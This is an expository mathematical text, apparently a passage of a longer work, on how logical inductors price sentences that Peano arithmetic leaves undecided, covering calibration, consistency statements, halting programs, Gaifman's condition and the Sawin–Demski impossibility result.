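The left-hand inequality holds because a settled price is a weighted average of the values in the consistent worlds, and an average can't be below the minimum. For the right-hand inequality, suppose all the settled prices are at least 30 cents, but again and again the nth sentence costs only 20 cents on day n. A trader can buy it at 20 cents, wait until its price has risen to nearly 30, sell it, and move on to the next cheap sentence, making nearly 10 cents each time regardless of whether the sentence is true.

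Affine Coherence implies that from some day onwards, the price of ψₙ on day n is above, say, 29 cents. The average price therefore eventually stays above 28 cents, even though none of the sentences is true in the standard model. Recurring Unbiasedness, which guarantees that the bias on decidable sentences keeps returning to zero, has no counterpart for the ψₙ.

This example was easy because one sentence on the list implies all the others. A program that refers to its own code gives a list without this feature. The program searches the proofs of PA for one that proves "this program does not print s" for some finite string s of 0s and 1s. If it finds one, it prints s and stops.

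If PA is consistent, the search never succeeds. Suppose the program found a proof that it does not print 0110. It would then print 0110, and PA would prove that it does, because a finite run can be checked step by step. PA would therefore be inconsistent. So the program runs forever without printing anything, and there is no string that PA can prove the program doesn't print. Let θₙ be the sentence "the program prints a string whose nth bit is 1". Every θₙ is false in the standard model.

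The sentences θₙ are also jointly consistent with PA. A refutation would be a finite proof, so it could use only finitely many of them, say some of the first thousand. But those are all true if the program prints a thousand 1s, and PA can't disprove that it does.

Uniform non-dogmatism applies to any computably listable set of sentences that is consistent with Γ, so there is a number ε > 0 such that every θₙ has a settled price of at least ε. Affine Coherence extends this bound to the daily prices, so from some day onwards, the price of θₙ on day n is above ε/2. Since the frequency of truth is 0, the bias never returns to zero.

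Calibration within price bands fails for the same reason. We can cover the range from ε/2 to 1 with finitely many narrow, overlapping bands that all start above zero. The prices must fall into at least one of these bands infinitely often, with weights that add up to infinity. No sentence in that band is true in the standard model, although all are priced well above zero.

This argument works only if the sentences are jointly consistent. Consider the sentences "the program prints a string of exactly n bits", for n = 1, 2, 3, …. They are also independent of PA and false in the standard model, but no two of them can be true together. Their settled prices therefore add up to at most 1 and tend to 0, and by Affine Coherence the price of the nth sentence on day n also tends to 0. These prices match the frequency of truth in the standard model and in every other completion, because at most one of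 the sentences is true in each.

### When completions disagree about the frequency

That last example suggests a way to avoid choosing one completion as the truth. We could ask for prices that are calibrated in all of them.

The inductor's prices cannot be calibrated in every completion of Γ for the symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, …, about which Γ has no axioms. One completion makes all of them true, and another makes all of them false. In a third, they are true and false in alternating blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, so the frequency of truth never converges. The prices are the same in all three, because no theorem of Γ distinguishes between them.

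If the first n sentences have an average price of a, the bias is a − 1 in the completion where all of them are true and a in the one where all are false. These two numbers differ by 1, so at least one has an absolute value of 0.5 or more. The same calculation applies to any forecaster, even one with unlimited computing power, so it can't count as a defect of the logical induction criterion.

This is consistent with Foster and Vohra's randomised forecaster, which comes close to calibration on every sequence, because that forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. The market has to price b₂ without being told whether b₁ is true.

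The same failure occurs for the sentences θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, … about the self-referential program. These are ordinary statements of arithmetic, but PA constrains their truth values no more than it constrains those of the meaningless symbols. For example, PA can't refute the claim that the program prints 101, which would make θ₁ true, θ₂ false and θ₃ true. It can't refute any other finite pattern, and since a proof uses only finitely many axioms, it can't refute any infinite pattern either. Some completions of PA therefore make every θₙ true, some make every θₙ false, and others give any frequency in between.

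Andrzej Mostowski proved in 1961 that arithmetic has a formula whose instances are completely independent of one another in this way. In 1962, Saul Kripke introduced "flexible" predicates, which can consistently be assumed to agree with any chosen predicate of a given logical complexity.

The standard model picks out one of these completions for the θₙ, the one in which every θₙ is false, but nothing picks out a completion for the bₙ.

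### A bet that never ends

Suppose a trader bets that PA is consistent by selling one share of "PA is inconsistent" every day at 30 cents. It must pay a dollar for each share if the sentence is true.

| Days of trading | Worth in worlds where PA is consistent | Worth in worlds where PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$0.30 | −$0.70 |
| 100 | +$30 | −$70 |
| 10,000 | +$3,000 | −$7,000 |

The losses in the last column are unbounded, so this trader doesn't exploit the market, and neither did the trader that bought Con(PA) every day at 50 cents.

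A more careful trader stops before its possible losses exceed 7 dollars. It can sell ten shares, which puts it 3 dollars ahead in the worlds where PA is consistent, and there its business ends. With a limit of 7 million dollars it could get 3 million dollars ahead, which is still a finite amount. In general, if the price is p and the trader accepts a loss of at most L dollars, it can gain at most

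L · p / (1 − p)

dollars from selling this sentence. Splitting the sales into smaller and smaller orders makes no difference, because every share sold adds gains and losses in the same ratio of 3 to 7. The trader in the proof of non-dogmatism could do better only because the price kept falling.

Suppose the same trader instead faces a sequence of false but decidable sentences, each priced at 30 cents and refuted after 1,000 days. It sells ten shares of the first sentence for 3 dollars, with a possible loss of 7 dollars. The refutation removes that possible loss from every plausible world, so the trader keeps the 3 dollars and sells ten shares of the next sentence. After a million days it has made 3,000 dollars and has never had more than 7 dollars at risk. If each refutation took longer than the last, the profits would grow more slowly but would still exceed every limit. A sale ties up the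 trader's budget permanently only if the sentence is never decided.

Spreading the risk over many sentences doesn't always help a trader. Suppose the θₙ all cost 30 cents and the trader sells one share of each. Every θₙ is false in the standard model, so the trader keeps 30 cents on each sale there. But on every day there is a plausible world in which all the sentences sold so far are true, and the trader loses 70 cents on each. By contrast, a trader that sells one share each of "the program prints a string of exactly n bits" owes a dollar at most once, provided it waits for proofs that no two of these sentences are both true. If their prices stayed at 30 cents, its income would grow without limit while its possible debt stayed at one dollar. So the market can't leave these prices at 30 cents, even though none of the sentences is ever decided.

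A trader can also get its money back by selling, as in the proof of Affine Coherence. The criterion therefore corrects the daily prices of independent sentences, but only towards the market's own later prices. Once a price has settled, a trader can't profit by selling later, and only a theorem could expose an error.

### Sequences with some independent sentences

A list of open mathematical questions may well contain some independent ones, and nobody may be able to tell which. Suppose an efficient program generates a list of sentences and, in the long run, Γ proves 60 per cent of them, refutes 30 per cent and leaves 10 per cent undecided.

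If the average price stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy one share of each sentence in a long run of 1,000 for 500 dollars. Once the deductive process had proved about 600 of them, the shares would be worth at least 600 dollars in every plausible world, even one where all the independent sentences were false. The trader would be certain of a 100-dollar profit without learning anything about the remaining sentences, and it could use this profit as security for its next purchase. If the average price stayed at 80 cents, the trader could sell one share of each sentence for 800 dollars and would eventually owe at most about 700, because Γ refutes 300 of the sentences.

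At average prices between 60 and 70 cents, neither trade guarantees a profit. If we replace the exact value of the trader's shares with their lowest possible value, the proof of Recurring Unbiasedness still works and shows that the average price has a limit point between 0.6 and 0.7. Whichever completion we choose as the truth, the fraction of sentences that are true is also eventually within any given margin of this range. So the average price repeatedly returns to within about 10 percentage points of the true frequency, a gap equal to the share of independent sentences.

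The calibration guarantee weakens gradually as the share of independent sentences grows. If 1 per cent of the sentences are independent, the guarantee is nearly as good as for a fully decidable sequence, but at 50 per cent it is poor. If every sentence is independent, the range runs from 0 to 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

### Combinations with a fixed total

The guarantee can be much stronger if the theory links the independent sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues describe seven sequences of sentences in which, for every n, exactly three of the seven nth sentences are true, but it is difficult to tell which three. A logical inductor learns to make the seven prices add up to about 3 dollars, even as new information changes the individual prices.

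We can divide the symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … into groups of seven and add, for each group, the axiom that exactly three of its members are true. The axioms allow all 35 ways of choosing the three, so each symbol is still independent. But a portfolio with one share of each member of a group is worth exactly $3 in every world consistent with Γ. If the seven prices added up to $3.50, a trader could sell the portfolio, owe exactly $3, and keep 50 cents. It could repeat this with every overpriced group, because its profit is certain as soon as the deductive process has listed the axiom, even if no one can ever find out which three members are true.

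In every completion, three sevenths of the symbols are true, counted over whole groups. The average price in a late group is also about three sevenths of a dollar, or 43 cents. So on average the prices match the frequency of truth in every completion, even though Γ never decides any of the sentences.

This does not determine how the 3 dollars are divided among the seven symbols in a group. One inductor may settle on about 43 cents for every symbol in the first million groups. Another may settle on 99 cents for the first three symbols of each of these groups and 0.75 cents for the other four, which also comes to 3 dollars. In some completions, all three million sentences that the second inductor prices at 99 cents are false.

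Garrabrant and colleagues prove the general theorem, *Affine Recurring Unbiasedness*, for portfolios A whose value Val(A) is the same in all worlds consistent with Γ. For any bounded sequence of such portfolios that an efficient program can write out, and any efficient weighting, the bias has 0 as a limit point. The bias is defined as it is for single decidable sentences, with Pₙ(Aₙ) replacing Pₙ(φₙ) and Val(Aₙ) replacing Thm(φₙ).

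For totals that are always 3, Affine Coherence already gives the stronger result that the price of the nth group on day n converges to 3 dollars. The unbiasedness theorem is more useful when the total is fixed but hard to find. Suppose the axioms say that three members of the nth group are true if the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is even, and four if it is odd. Γ still leaves every individual symbol undecided but decides the total, although the calculation may take longer than the age of the universe. Once the digit is known, the portfolio is worth the same amount, either 3 or 4 dollars, in every plausible world, and traders get back the money they had tied up in it.

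If no efficient method can predict the parity of these digits, and half of them are even, then the price of the nth portfolio on day n converges to 3.50 dollars, by another theorem of the same family. The price of a single decidable sentence about such a digit behaves the same way, but no sentence in the portfolio is ever decided.

The method also works when the theory narrows down a total without fixing it. Suppose we replace the axioms about groups of seven with "b₁ or b₂", "b₃ or b₄" and so on. At least half of the symbols are then true in every completion. We can treat the frequency of true symbols among the first n as a portfolio holding 1/n of a share in each. By Affine Coherence, the day-n prices of those symbols must average at least 50 cents in the long run. The axioms don't constrain the average between 50 cents and a dollar. Without any axioms, the frequency can be anything from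 0 to 1, as it could when the symbols were completely free.

### The frequency that the settled prices predict

In one sense, the settled prices of independent sentences are always calibrated. They form a probability measure over the completions of Γ, and we can use this measure to calculate an expected frequency of truth. Garrabrant and colleagues define expected values for quantities that Γ describes, and show that in the limit they are averages over the consistent worlds, weighted by this measure. A sentence with a settled price of 0.8 is true in completions with a total weight of 0.8, so it contributes exactly 0.8 to the expected number of truths. The expected frequency of truth among the first n sentences is therefore

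(P∞(φ₁) + … + P∞(φₙ)) / n,

which is their average settled price. If we select only sentences that settle between 79 and 81 cents, the expected frequency of truth among them lies between 79 and 81 per cent.

This agreement is not evidence that the prices are accurate. We used the prices to define the measure and then compared them with it, so any coherent prices would match. If one inductor settles φ at 0.9 and another at 0.1, each inductor's prices still match its own expected frequencies perfectly.

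Even under the inductor's own probability measure, the actual frequency of truths may be far from the expected one. Suppose that two inductors each settle on a probability of 80 per cent for every one of a hundred free symbols. The first treats the symbols as statistically independent, so it puts more than 95 per cent of the weight on completions in which between 72 and 88 of them are true. The second puts nearly 80 per cent of the weight on completions in which all hundred are true, and nearly all the rest on completions in which all hundred are false. Both expect 80 truths on average, but under the second measure a result anywhere near 80 is extremely unlikely.

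The effect is even stronger if Γ contains axioms that make all the symbols equivalent. An inductor can settle each symbol at probability 1/2, but the frequency of truth is 0 or 1 in every completion. The measure therefore assigns probability 1 to a permanent error of 50 percentage points.

Dawid's theorem shows that a coherent weather forecaster must be certain of being calibrated, but his forecaster conditions each forecast on the previous outcomes. Settled prices are not conditioned in this way. If we replace the settled price of φₙ with its probability given the truth values of φ₁, …, φₙ₋₁ in some completion, Dawid's theorem implies that these conditional probabilities are calibrated in all completions outside a set with zero weight. For the equivalent symbols, the conditional probability is 0.5 for the first symbol and 0 or 1 for all the others, which is perfectly calibrated after the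 first.

The sentences θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, … about the self-referential program show how much the missing outcomes matter. All of them are false in the standard model, yet their settled prices stay above ε. Suppose someone reliably announced that θ₁ is false, then θ₂, and so on. By uniform non-dogmatism, the probability that the first n are all false is at least some fixed positive number for every n. This probability is a product of n factors, each the probability that the next sentence is false given that the earlier ones are. If infinitely many of these factors were below, say, 0.99, the product would shrink to zero, so the factors must tend to 1. The probability of θₙ given that the earlier sentences are false therefore tends to 0, which is the correct value in the standard model. The unconditional price can't do the same, because PA never proves that any of these sentences is false.

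Such announcements would also not be guaranteed to produce calibration in the standard model on every list, because the result allows exceptions on sets of completions with zero weight. The sentences that are true of the natural numbers form a single completion of PA, and no program can compute which sentences these are, even in the limit. By the earlier argument for bit streams of this kind, every logical inductor gives that completion zero weight.

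## True general claims that cannot be proved: consistency, halting and universal statements

Con(PA) combines infinitely many claims: no proof from the axioms of PA with up to 10 symbols ends in a contradiction, none with up to 100 symbols does, and so on. PA can prove each of these claims separately, and a logical inductor eventually assigns them probabilities close to 1, but its probability for Con(PA) itself settles at a lower value.

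### Consistency up to a given length

Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, such as f(n) = Ack(n, n). Let the nth sentence of a sequence be "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if PA is consistent, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1 dollar.

Each of these sentences is a theorem of PA, because there are only finitely many strings of at most f(n) symbols and PA can verify one by one that none of them is a proof of a contradiction. This verification may be extremely long, but the sentences themselves are quick to write out, and for any such sequence of theorems the day-n prices tend to 1.

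*Uniform coherence*, an earlier criterion for assigning probabilities to sentences, has the same consequence for "PA is consistent on proofs of length up to n", an example from *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, and doesn't require a market. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) gives a closely related criterion for triples of sentences. If an efficient program lists triples and the theory proves that exactly one sentence in each is true, the day-n probabilities of the sentences in the nth triple must add up to nearly 1 for large n. The nth triple can consist of the nth theorem and two copies of a plain contradiction. The probability of the contradiction tends to 0, so the day-n probability of the nth theorem must tend to 1.

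The result also applies to theories stronger than PA, such as ZFC, which, unlike PA, proves Con(PA). If ZFC is consistent, an inductor over PA learns to assign probability near 1 to "no proof of a contradiction from ZFC has f(n) or fewer symbols". For each n, PA proves this sentence through a check of finitely many strings, whether or not the axioms of ZFC are true.

The crude rule of treating every theory as consistent until a contradiction turns up would do equally well here, but it does badly with inconsistent theories whose contradictions are hard to find. For example, let mₙ be a program that halts after Ack(n, n) steps, and let the nth theory be PA with the false axiom "mₙ runs forever". Every such theory is inconsistent, because PA proves that mₙ halts. A logical inductor does better. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any efficiently generated list of inconsistent theories,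 the probability it assigns on day n to "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to 1.

None of this pushes the price of Con(PA) to 1, because Con(PA) is independent and its settled price must stay below 1. Suppose it settles at 70 cents, as in the earlier example. On a late day n, the prices are then roughly as follows:

- "No contradiction has Ack(n, n) or fewer symbols" costs almost 1 dollar.
- "PA is consistent" costs 70 cents.
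- "PA is inconsistent, but every contradiction has more than Ack(n, n) symbols" costs 30 cents.

The same is true if we replace Ack(n, n) with any other computable function. The inductor continues to assign a probability of 30% to PA being inconsistent, but almost no probability to a contradiction having a proof within any length that a program can compute.

### Where the remaining 30 cents go

The 30 cents are the weight of the completions in which PA is inconsistent. These completions describe structures that contain non-standard numbers as well as the ordinary ones.

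We can see why PA allows such elements by adding a new name c to its language, with the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these axioms, say those up to c > 1,000. But the ordinary numbers satisfy PA and all of those axioms if c stands for 1,001. PA and the new axioms are therefore consistent together, and by Gödel's completeness theorem some structure satisfies them all. In that structure, c is greater than every ordinary number.

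All theorems of PA hold in the structure, so c has a successor c + 1 and a predecessor c − 1, is either even or odd, and is a product of primes in the sense that PA can express. There is no smallest non-standard number, because c − 1 is non-standard whenever c is.

The induction axioms don't rule this out, because PA includes them only for properties that its own language can express, and no formula of that language picks out exactly the ordinary numbers in such a structure. If one did, induction would imply that every number is ordinary, since zero is ordinary and so is the successor of any ordinary number.

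In a model of PA where Con(PA) is false, some element d meets the arithmetical definition of "code of a proof of a contradiction". For each ordinary number k, PA proves that k is not such a code, so d must be non-standard, and so must the number of symbols in the "proof" it encodes. "No proof of a contradiction has k or fewer symbols" is therefore true in this model for every ordinary k, even though Con(PA) is false.

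A faster-growing function f doesn't help. If n is an ordinary number, so is f(n), since a program can compute it in finitely many steps. The limit on proof length therefore never reaches the length that d encodes.

### A program that searches for a contradiction

One could object that the results about finite lengths concern only computations that look for contradictions, not the axioms of PA. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this description and go on to the halting problem.

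Let Search be a program that goes through all strings of symbols in order of length, checks whether each is a proof of a contradiction from PA, and halts if it finds one. PA proves that "Search halts" and "PA is inconsistent" are equivalent, so "Search halts" also settles at 30 cents in the example.

We can modify the program so that PA can prove whether the program halts. Let Stopₙ search all strings of up to Ack(n, n) symbols for a proof of a contradiction in PA and then halt, whatever it finds. Let Loopₙ search the same strings, halt if it finds such a proof, and otherwise loop forever. If PA is consistent, every Stopₙ halts and every Loopₙ runs forever, and for each n PA can prove both facts by carrying out the finite search.

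Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems that cover these programs:

- If an efficient program lists programs that all halt, the price of "the nth program halts" on day n tends to 1. It doesn't matter how long they run, as long as their code is quick to write out.
- If an efficient program lists programs that provably never halt, the price of "the nth program halts" on day n tends to 0.
- If an efficient program lists programs that never halt, provably or not, and f is any computable function, then the price of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" on day n tends to 0.

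Giving every program a 100 per cent chance of halting would satisfy the theorem about halting programs, but the theorem about provable non-halting excludes this. To apply the last theorem to Search, we use a list that repeats Search every day. PA refutes "Search halts within f(n) steps" by following the run for f(n) steps, so this sentence is decidable even though "Search halts" is not.

| Sentence | What PA does with it | Price on a late day n |
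|---|---|---|
| Stopₙ halts | proves it | near $1 |
| Loopₙ halts | refutes it | near $0 |
| Search halts within Ack(n, n) steps | refutes it | near $0 |
| Search halts | leaves it open | about $0.30 |
| Search halts, but after more than Ack(n, n) steps | leaves it open | about $0.30 |

How late the day must be depends on f, and a faster-growing function may need a much later day. Some programs that halt only after a very long run may have prices much like those of Search until they halt.

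The deadline has to be computable. Let B(n) be the largest number of steps that any halting program of at most n symbols takes to halt. No program can compute B, because we could then solve the halting problem by running each program for B(n) steps and seeing whether it had stopped. If Search has 5,000 symbols, PA proves for every n of at least 5,000 that Search halts within B(n) steps if it halts at all. "Search halts within B(n) steps" is then equivalent to "Search halts", so its price on day n tends to 30 cents, not 0.

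### Levels of general claims and Gaifman's condition

Logicians classify sentences of arithmetic by the quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") at the front. What follows the quantifiers must be a property that a finite calculation can check, such as "x is prime" or "the program has halted by step x". The levels that matter here are the following:

| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | there is an x such that … | Search halts |
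| Π₁ | for every x, … | PA is consistent |
| Π₂ | for every x there is a y such that … | there are infinitely many twin primes |

The last example has this form because it means that for every number x there is a larger number y such that y and y + 2 are both prime. "This program halts on every input" is also a Π₂ sentence, since it means that for every input there is a step by which the program has halted.

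PA proves every true Σ₁ sentence, because a proof only has to verify one example. It also refutes every false Π₁ sentence, by verifying a counterexample. So the simplest true sentences that PA can leave undecided are Π₁ sentences, called *universal claims* in the rest of this section.

In 1964, Gaifman proposed a condition that links a general claim to its instances. For any property ψ, it requires

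P(for every x, ψ(x)) = lim P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)),

where the limit is taken as n grows. The general claim implies each of the conjunctions on the right, so its probability can't be higher than any of theirs. *Gaifman's condition* adds that it can't be lower than their limit either.

The settled prices of a logical inductor over PA violate this condition. Let ψ(x) be "no contradiction has x or fewer symbols". PA proves every finite conjunction of instances, so they all settle at 1 and the right-hand side is 1, while the left-hand side is 0.7 in the example. The remaining 0.3 is the probability of completions in which the only counterexamples are non-standard numbers. The condition holds for universal claims that PA proves, where both sides are 1, and for false ones, where both sides are 0, but it fails for every true universal claim that PA does not prove.

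### Learning a general law from examples

The main reason for wanting Gaifman's condition is that a reasoner needs it to become certain of a general law from its instances. Hutter and colleagues make this precise. The probability of "for every x, ψ(x)", given the first n instances, tends to 1 exactly if the law satisfies Gaifman's condition and has a probability above zero to begin with. Since the law implies its instances, this conditional probability is simply

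P(for every x, ψ(x)) / P(the first n instances).

For example, we can number the ravens 0, 1, 2, … and add a new predicate to the language for "raven x is black", with no axioms about it. Suppose the law "all ravens are black" has probability 0.2. If the probability that the first n ravens are all black falls towards 0.2 as n grows, the ratio of 0.2 to this probability tends to 1, and seeing enough black ravens makes the law practically certain. If it levels off at 0.25, the ratio tends to 0.2/0.25, and the law's probability never rises above 80 per cent, however many black ravens are seen.

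Under the settled prices of a logical inductor over PA, the probability that the first n ravens are black levels off, as n grows, above the probability of the law that all ravens are black. The sentences "the first n ravens are black, but some raven is not", for n = 1, 2, 3, …, are jointly consistent with PA, because the non-black raven can have a non-standard number. By uniform non-dogmatism, their settled prices have a common lower bound ε > 0. The probability that the first n ravens are black therefore exceeds the probability of the law by at least ε for every n, so conditioning on more black ravens cannot bring the law arbitrarily close to certainty.

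This problem doesn't affect predictions about particular ravens. The probability that the first n are black has a positive limit, so the probability that the next one is black, given the first n, tends to 1. The same is true of the next thousand. The doubt that remains in the limit is all about ravens with non-standard numbers, which can never be observed, so someone who cares only about predicting observations can ignore it. But a person who says "all ravens are black" means only the ordinary ravens, and if those are all black, 80 per cent is the wrong probability for that claim.

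Hutter and colleagues avoid the problem by giving weight only to *separating* interpretations, in which any two functions that differ do so for some argument that the language can name. Any general law that fails in such an interpretation then has a named exception, and for natural numbers the names 0, 1, 2 and so on are enough. They prove that some probability assignment satisfies Gaifman's condition and gives every sentence with a separating model a probability above zero. Such an assignment can confirm every general law that is true in some separating model. However, it can't also follow the strict version of Cromwell's rule. Over PA, that rule requires a positive probability for "PA is inconsistent", while Gaifman's condition requires a probability of zero.

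Gaifman and Marc Snir had taken a similar approach in 1982. They started from the language of arithmetic, added predicates for empirical matters, and considered only structures whose numbers are the standard natural numbers. Every arithmetical truth then has probability 1, and all uncertainty is about the empirical predicates. This is a natural choice if arithmetic is used only to help state scientific hypotheses.

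However, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that no formula of arithmetic can define such a probability function, even approximately. Such a formula would let us define the set of arithmetical sentences with probability 1, which are exactly the true ones, and Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth rules that out. If a process computes new probabilities every day and they converge, their limit is definable, so no such process can converge to a probability function of Gaifman and Snir's kind.

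Gaifman and Snir knew of this problem and proposed calling a probability function definable if a formula defines its values on empirical sentences without quantifiers, because these values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that the definable part then contains hardly any arithmetic, which defeats the purpose of having a rich language.

Dropping the requirement that arithmetical truths have probability 1 doesn't help, because Gaifman's condition implies it. Suppose a probability function is coherent over PA and satisfies the condition for all formulas. PA proves every true sentence that a finite calculation can check, so these have probability 1. If a true sentence begins with "there is", it has a true instance and is at least as probable as that instance. If it begins with "for every", all its instances are true, and if they have probability 1, Gaifman's condition gives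 the whole sentence probability 1. Repeating these steps one quantifier at a time shows that every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1.

Mercier and colleagues therefore drop the fixed domain of ordinary numbers and define probabilities in terms of what a theory proves. Some of these probability functions can be defined in arithmetic, but they are still not computable.

### The price of believing every true universal claim

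A weaker demand applies Gaifman's idea only to universal claims (Π₁ sentences). As a reasoner sees more and more instances of such a claim, the probability it gives the claim should tend to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues list this among the properties one might want from a good reasoner. Under this demand, the probabilities of Con(PA) and "Search runs forever" would both settle at 1.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that even this modest demand is too strong for a computable reasoner. If computable probabilities converge to 1 on all true Π₁ sentences and have some plausible coherence properties, then some short, true Π₂ sentences must have arbitrarily low probabilities in the limit. The abstract for their result appears in MIRI's *New report* (2014).

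The following reconstruction of a proof, which may differ from Sawin and Demski's own, shows how this can happen. It makes three assumptions about the probabilities:

- A program can compute the probability of every sentence on every day, and each sentence's probability converges.
- The limit is 1 for every true universal claim.
- If PA proves that two sentences are not both true, their limits add up to at most 1.

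Gödel's methods give us a sentence G that refers to its own probability:

"For every day n there is a later day m on which the probability of G is below 1 per cent."

A program can compute the probability of G on any given day, so G is a Π₂ sentence.

Suppose that G is false. Then after some day, say day 500, the probability of G is never below 1 per cent. Let H be the sentence "on every day after day 500, the probability of G is at least 1 per cent". H is a true universal claim, so its probability converges to 1. PA proves that G and H are not both true, so the probability of G must converge to 0. But this contradicts H, which is true, so G is true.

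Since G is true, its probability falls below 1 per cent infinitely often. That probability also converges, so its limit is at most 1 per cent. We could replace 1 per cent with one in a trillion, or with 1/Ack(10, 10), and G would hardly get any longer.

The limiting probability of a true sentence can even be exactly 0. Let G′ be the sentence "for every k and every day n, there is a later day on which the probability of G′ is below 1/k". G′ is still a Π₂ sentence, and the same argument shows that it is true and that its limit is 0. A non-dogmatic reasoner can't have this limit, because PA does not refute a true sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski for the result that no computable process can approach probabilities that are non-dogmatic, coherent in a weak sense, and equal to 1 for every true universal claim.

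The proof requires coherence only in a weak sense, so a reasoner can meet all three of its assumptions without being fully coherent. Consider a reasoner that gives probability 1 to every theorem found so far and every universal claim not yet refuted, and 0 to everything else. It meets the assumptions because the sentences with a limit of 1 are all true, so no two of them can conflict. But it may give 0 to both a Π₂ sentence and its negation, in which case its limits are not fully coherent.

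Full coherence rules out even this option. Garrabrant and colleagues note that computable approximation, coherence in the limit and certainty about all true universal claims can't all hold together, with or without non-dogmatism. One can show this with a slightly more complicated sentence D. Since the probability of D converges, it must eventually stay above 1/3, eventually stay below 2/3, or both. Let D state that there is a day n from which its probability always stays below 2/3, and that there is no day up to and including n from which its probability always stays above 1/3.

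If D is true, its probability stays below 2/3 from a certain day on. This is a true universal claim, and together with finitely many facts that PA can check, it implies D. Coherence then gives D a limiting probability of 1, which is impossible because its probability stays below 2/3. If D is false, its probability stays above 1/3 from a certain day on. This is also a true universal claim, and it implies "not D" in the same way, so D must have a limiting probability of 0, which is impossible too.

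Neither argument relies on traders or prices, so the conclusion also holds for Demski's 2012 algorithm and for every algorithm that meets the criterion in *Inductive Coherence*. These algorithms have coherent limits that a program can approximate, so each must assign some true universal claims a limiting probability below 1. Hutter and colleagues' probabilities satisfy Gaifman's condition, so no program can approximate them.

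The impossibility concerns all true universal claims together, not any particular one. A computable reasoner can be certain of Con(PA) if it takes Con(PA) as an axiom, but some other true universal claim will still have a limiting probability below 1. A logical inductor over PA leaves more claims below 1 than the theorem requires, because non-dogmatism applies to every universal claim that PA doesn't prove, including those, such as Con(PA), that most mathematicians would accept.

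## How long settling takes, and why the final prices cannot be computed in advance

The price of every sentence converges, but the convergence theorem gives no date by which a price is close to its limit. For PA, no program can give such a date for every sentence, or even for every sentence that PA never decides. The learning theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues describe the price of the nth sentence on day n for all large enough n, without specifying how large n has to be.

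### A table of sentences against days

Suppose an efficient program lists the sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, and we write the market's prices in a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Here is part of such a table for a list of theorems. The prices are invented, and the deductive process takes 2ⁿ days to prove φₙ.

| Sentence | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Day 1,000 | Day of proof |
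|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | **0.50** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| φ₁₀ | 0.50 | **0.60** | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1,024 |
| φ₁₀₀ | 0.50 | 0.55 | **0.85** | 0.98 | about 10³⁰ |
| φ₁₀₀₀ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | **0.98** | about 10³⁰¹ |

Each bold price on the diagonal is the price of the nth sentence on day n. These prices tend to 1 for any efficiently generated list of theorems and to 0 for any efficiently generated list of refutable sentences, by the *Provability Induction* theorem used above.

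Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although Γ can't prove this in general. For each particular n, Γ can prove it by running the program. The run may take extremely long, but the sentence about n is short, so for large n its price is close to 1 by day n. They compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated conjectures without proof. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could trust later ones before checking them.

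The theorem holds because a trader could otherwise make unlimited profit, which a logical inductor does not allow. The trader buys a share of φₙ when its price on day n is below 90 cents, waits for the proof, and then looks for the next sentence in the sequence priced below 90 cents. Each round earns at least 10 cents, so there can only be finitely many rounds.

For LIA, we can calculate a maximum number of rounds. TradingFirm gains at most 1 dollar, and its traders' combined losses are at most 2 dollars, so no trader's gain, multiplied by its weight in the firm, can exceed 3 dollars. If our trader is the hundredth on the list and has a budget of 1 dollar, its weight is 2⁻¹⁰¹, so it can gain at most 3 · 2¹⁰¹ dollars, which allows fewer than 10³² rounds. But we can't tell from this maximum when the last round will take place. A round lasts until a proof appears, and the prices may be accurate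 for a billion years before the next round begins.

The general definition leaves the date open too. A logical inductor assigns the probabilities pₙ to the sentences φₙ *in a timely manner* if for every ε > 0 there is a day N such that

|Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| < ε for all n > N.

The definition places no restriction on N, which may be 10 or Ack(10, 10).

The choice of the diagonal matters little. If an efficient program can list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, another can list only φ₁, φ₄, φ₉, …, and the theorem applies to that list too. The price of φₙ² (the sentence numbered n²) is therefore close to 1 on any late enough day n. The same is true for any other polynomial in n, though each may need a different N.

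By the *Persistence of Knowledge* theorem, if the settled prices of φₙ approach some efficiently computable numbers pₙ, then the largest distance between pₙ and the price of φₙ on day n or any later day tends to zero as n grows. This holds even if the sentences are undecidable. For example, if the settled prices of the free symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … approach 50 cents, then for all large enough n, the price of bₙ stays between 49 and 51 cents from day n onward.

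*Preemptive Learning* applies even if no efficient program can compute the settled prices. For each sentence φₙ, take the highest price it reaches on day n or later (strictly, the least upper bound of these prices). The theorem states that these highest prices have the same long-run floor as the diagonal prices:

lim inf Pₙ(φₙ) = lim inf (sup Pₘ(φₙ) over all days m ≥ n).

For example, if the price of every sentence far enough down the list reaches 70 cents on day n or later, where n is the sentence's position, then its price on day n must eventually stay above 69 cents as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep buying at 69 cents or less and selling later at 70. Likewise, if the price of every such sentence falls to 30 cents on day n or later, its price on day n must eventually stay below 31 cents.

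Suppose the price of each sentence "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7" is 10 cents for a long time before a calculation moves it to 1 dollar or to 0. The sentence's highest later price is then at least 10 cents and its lowest is at most 10 cents, so its price on day n must approach 10 cents as n grows.

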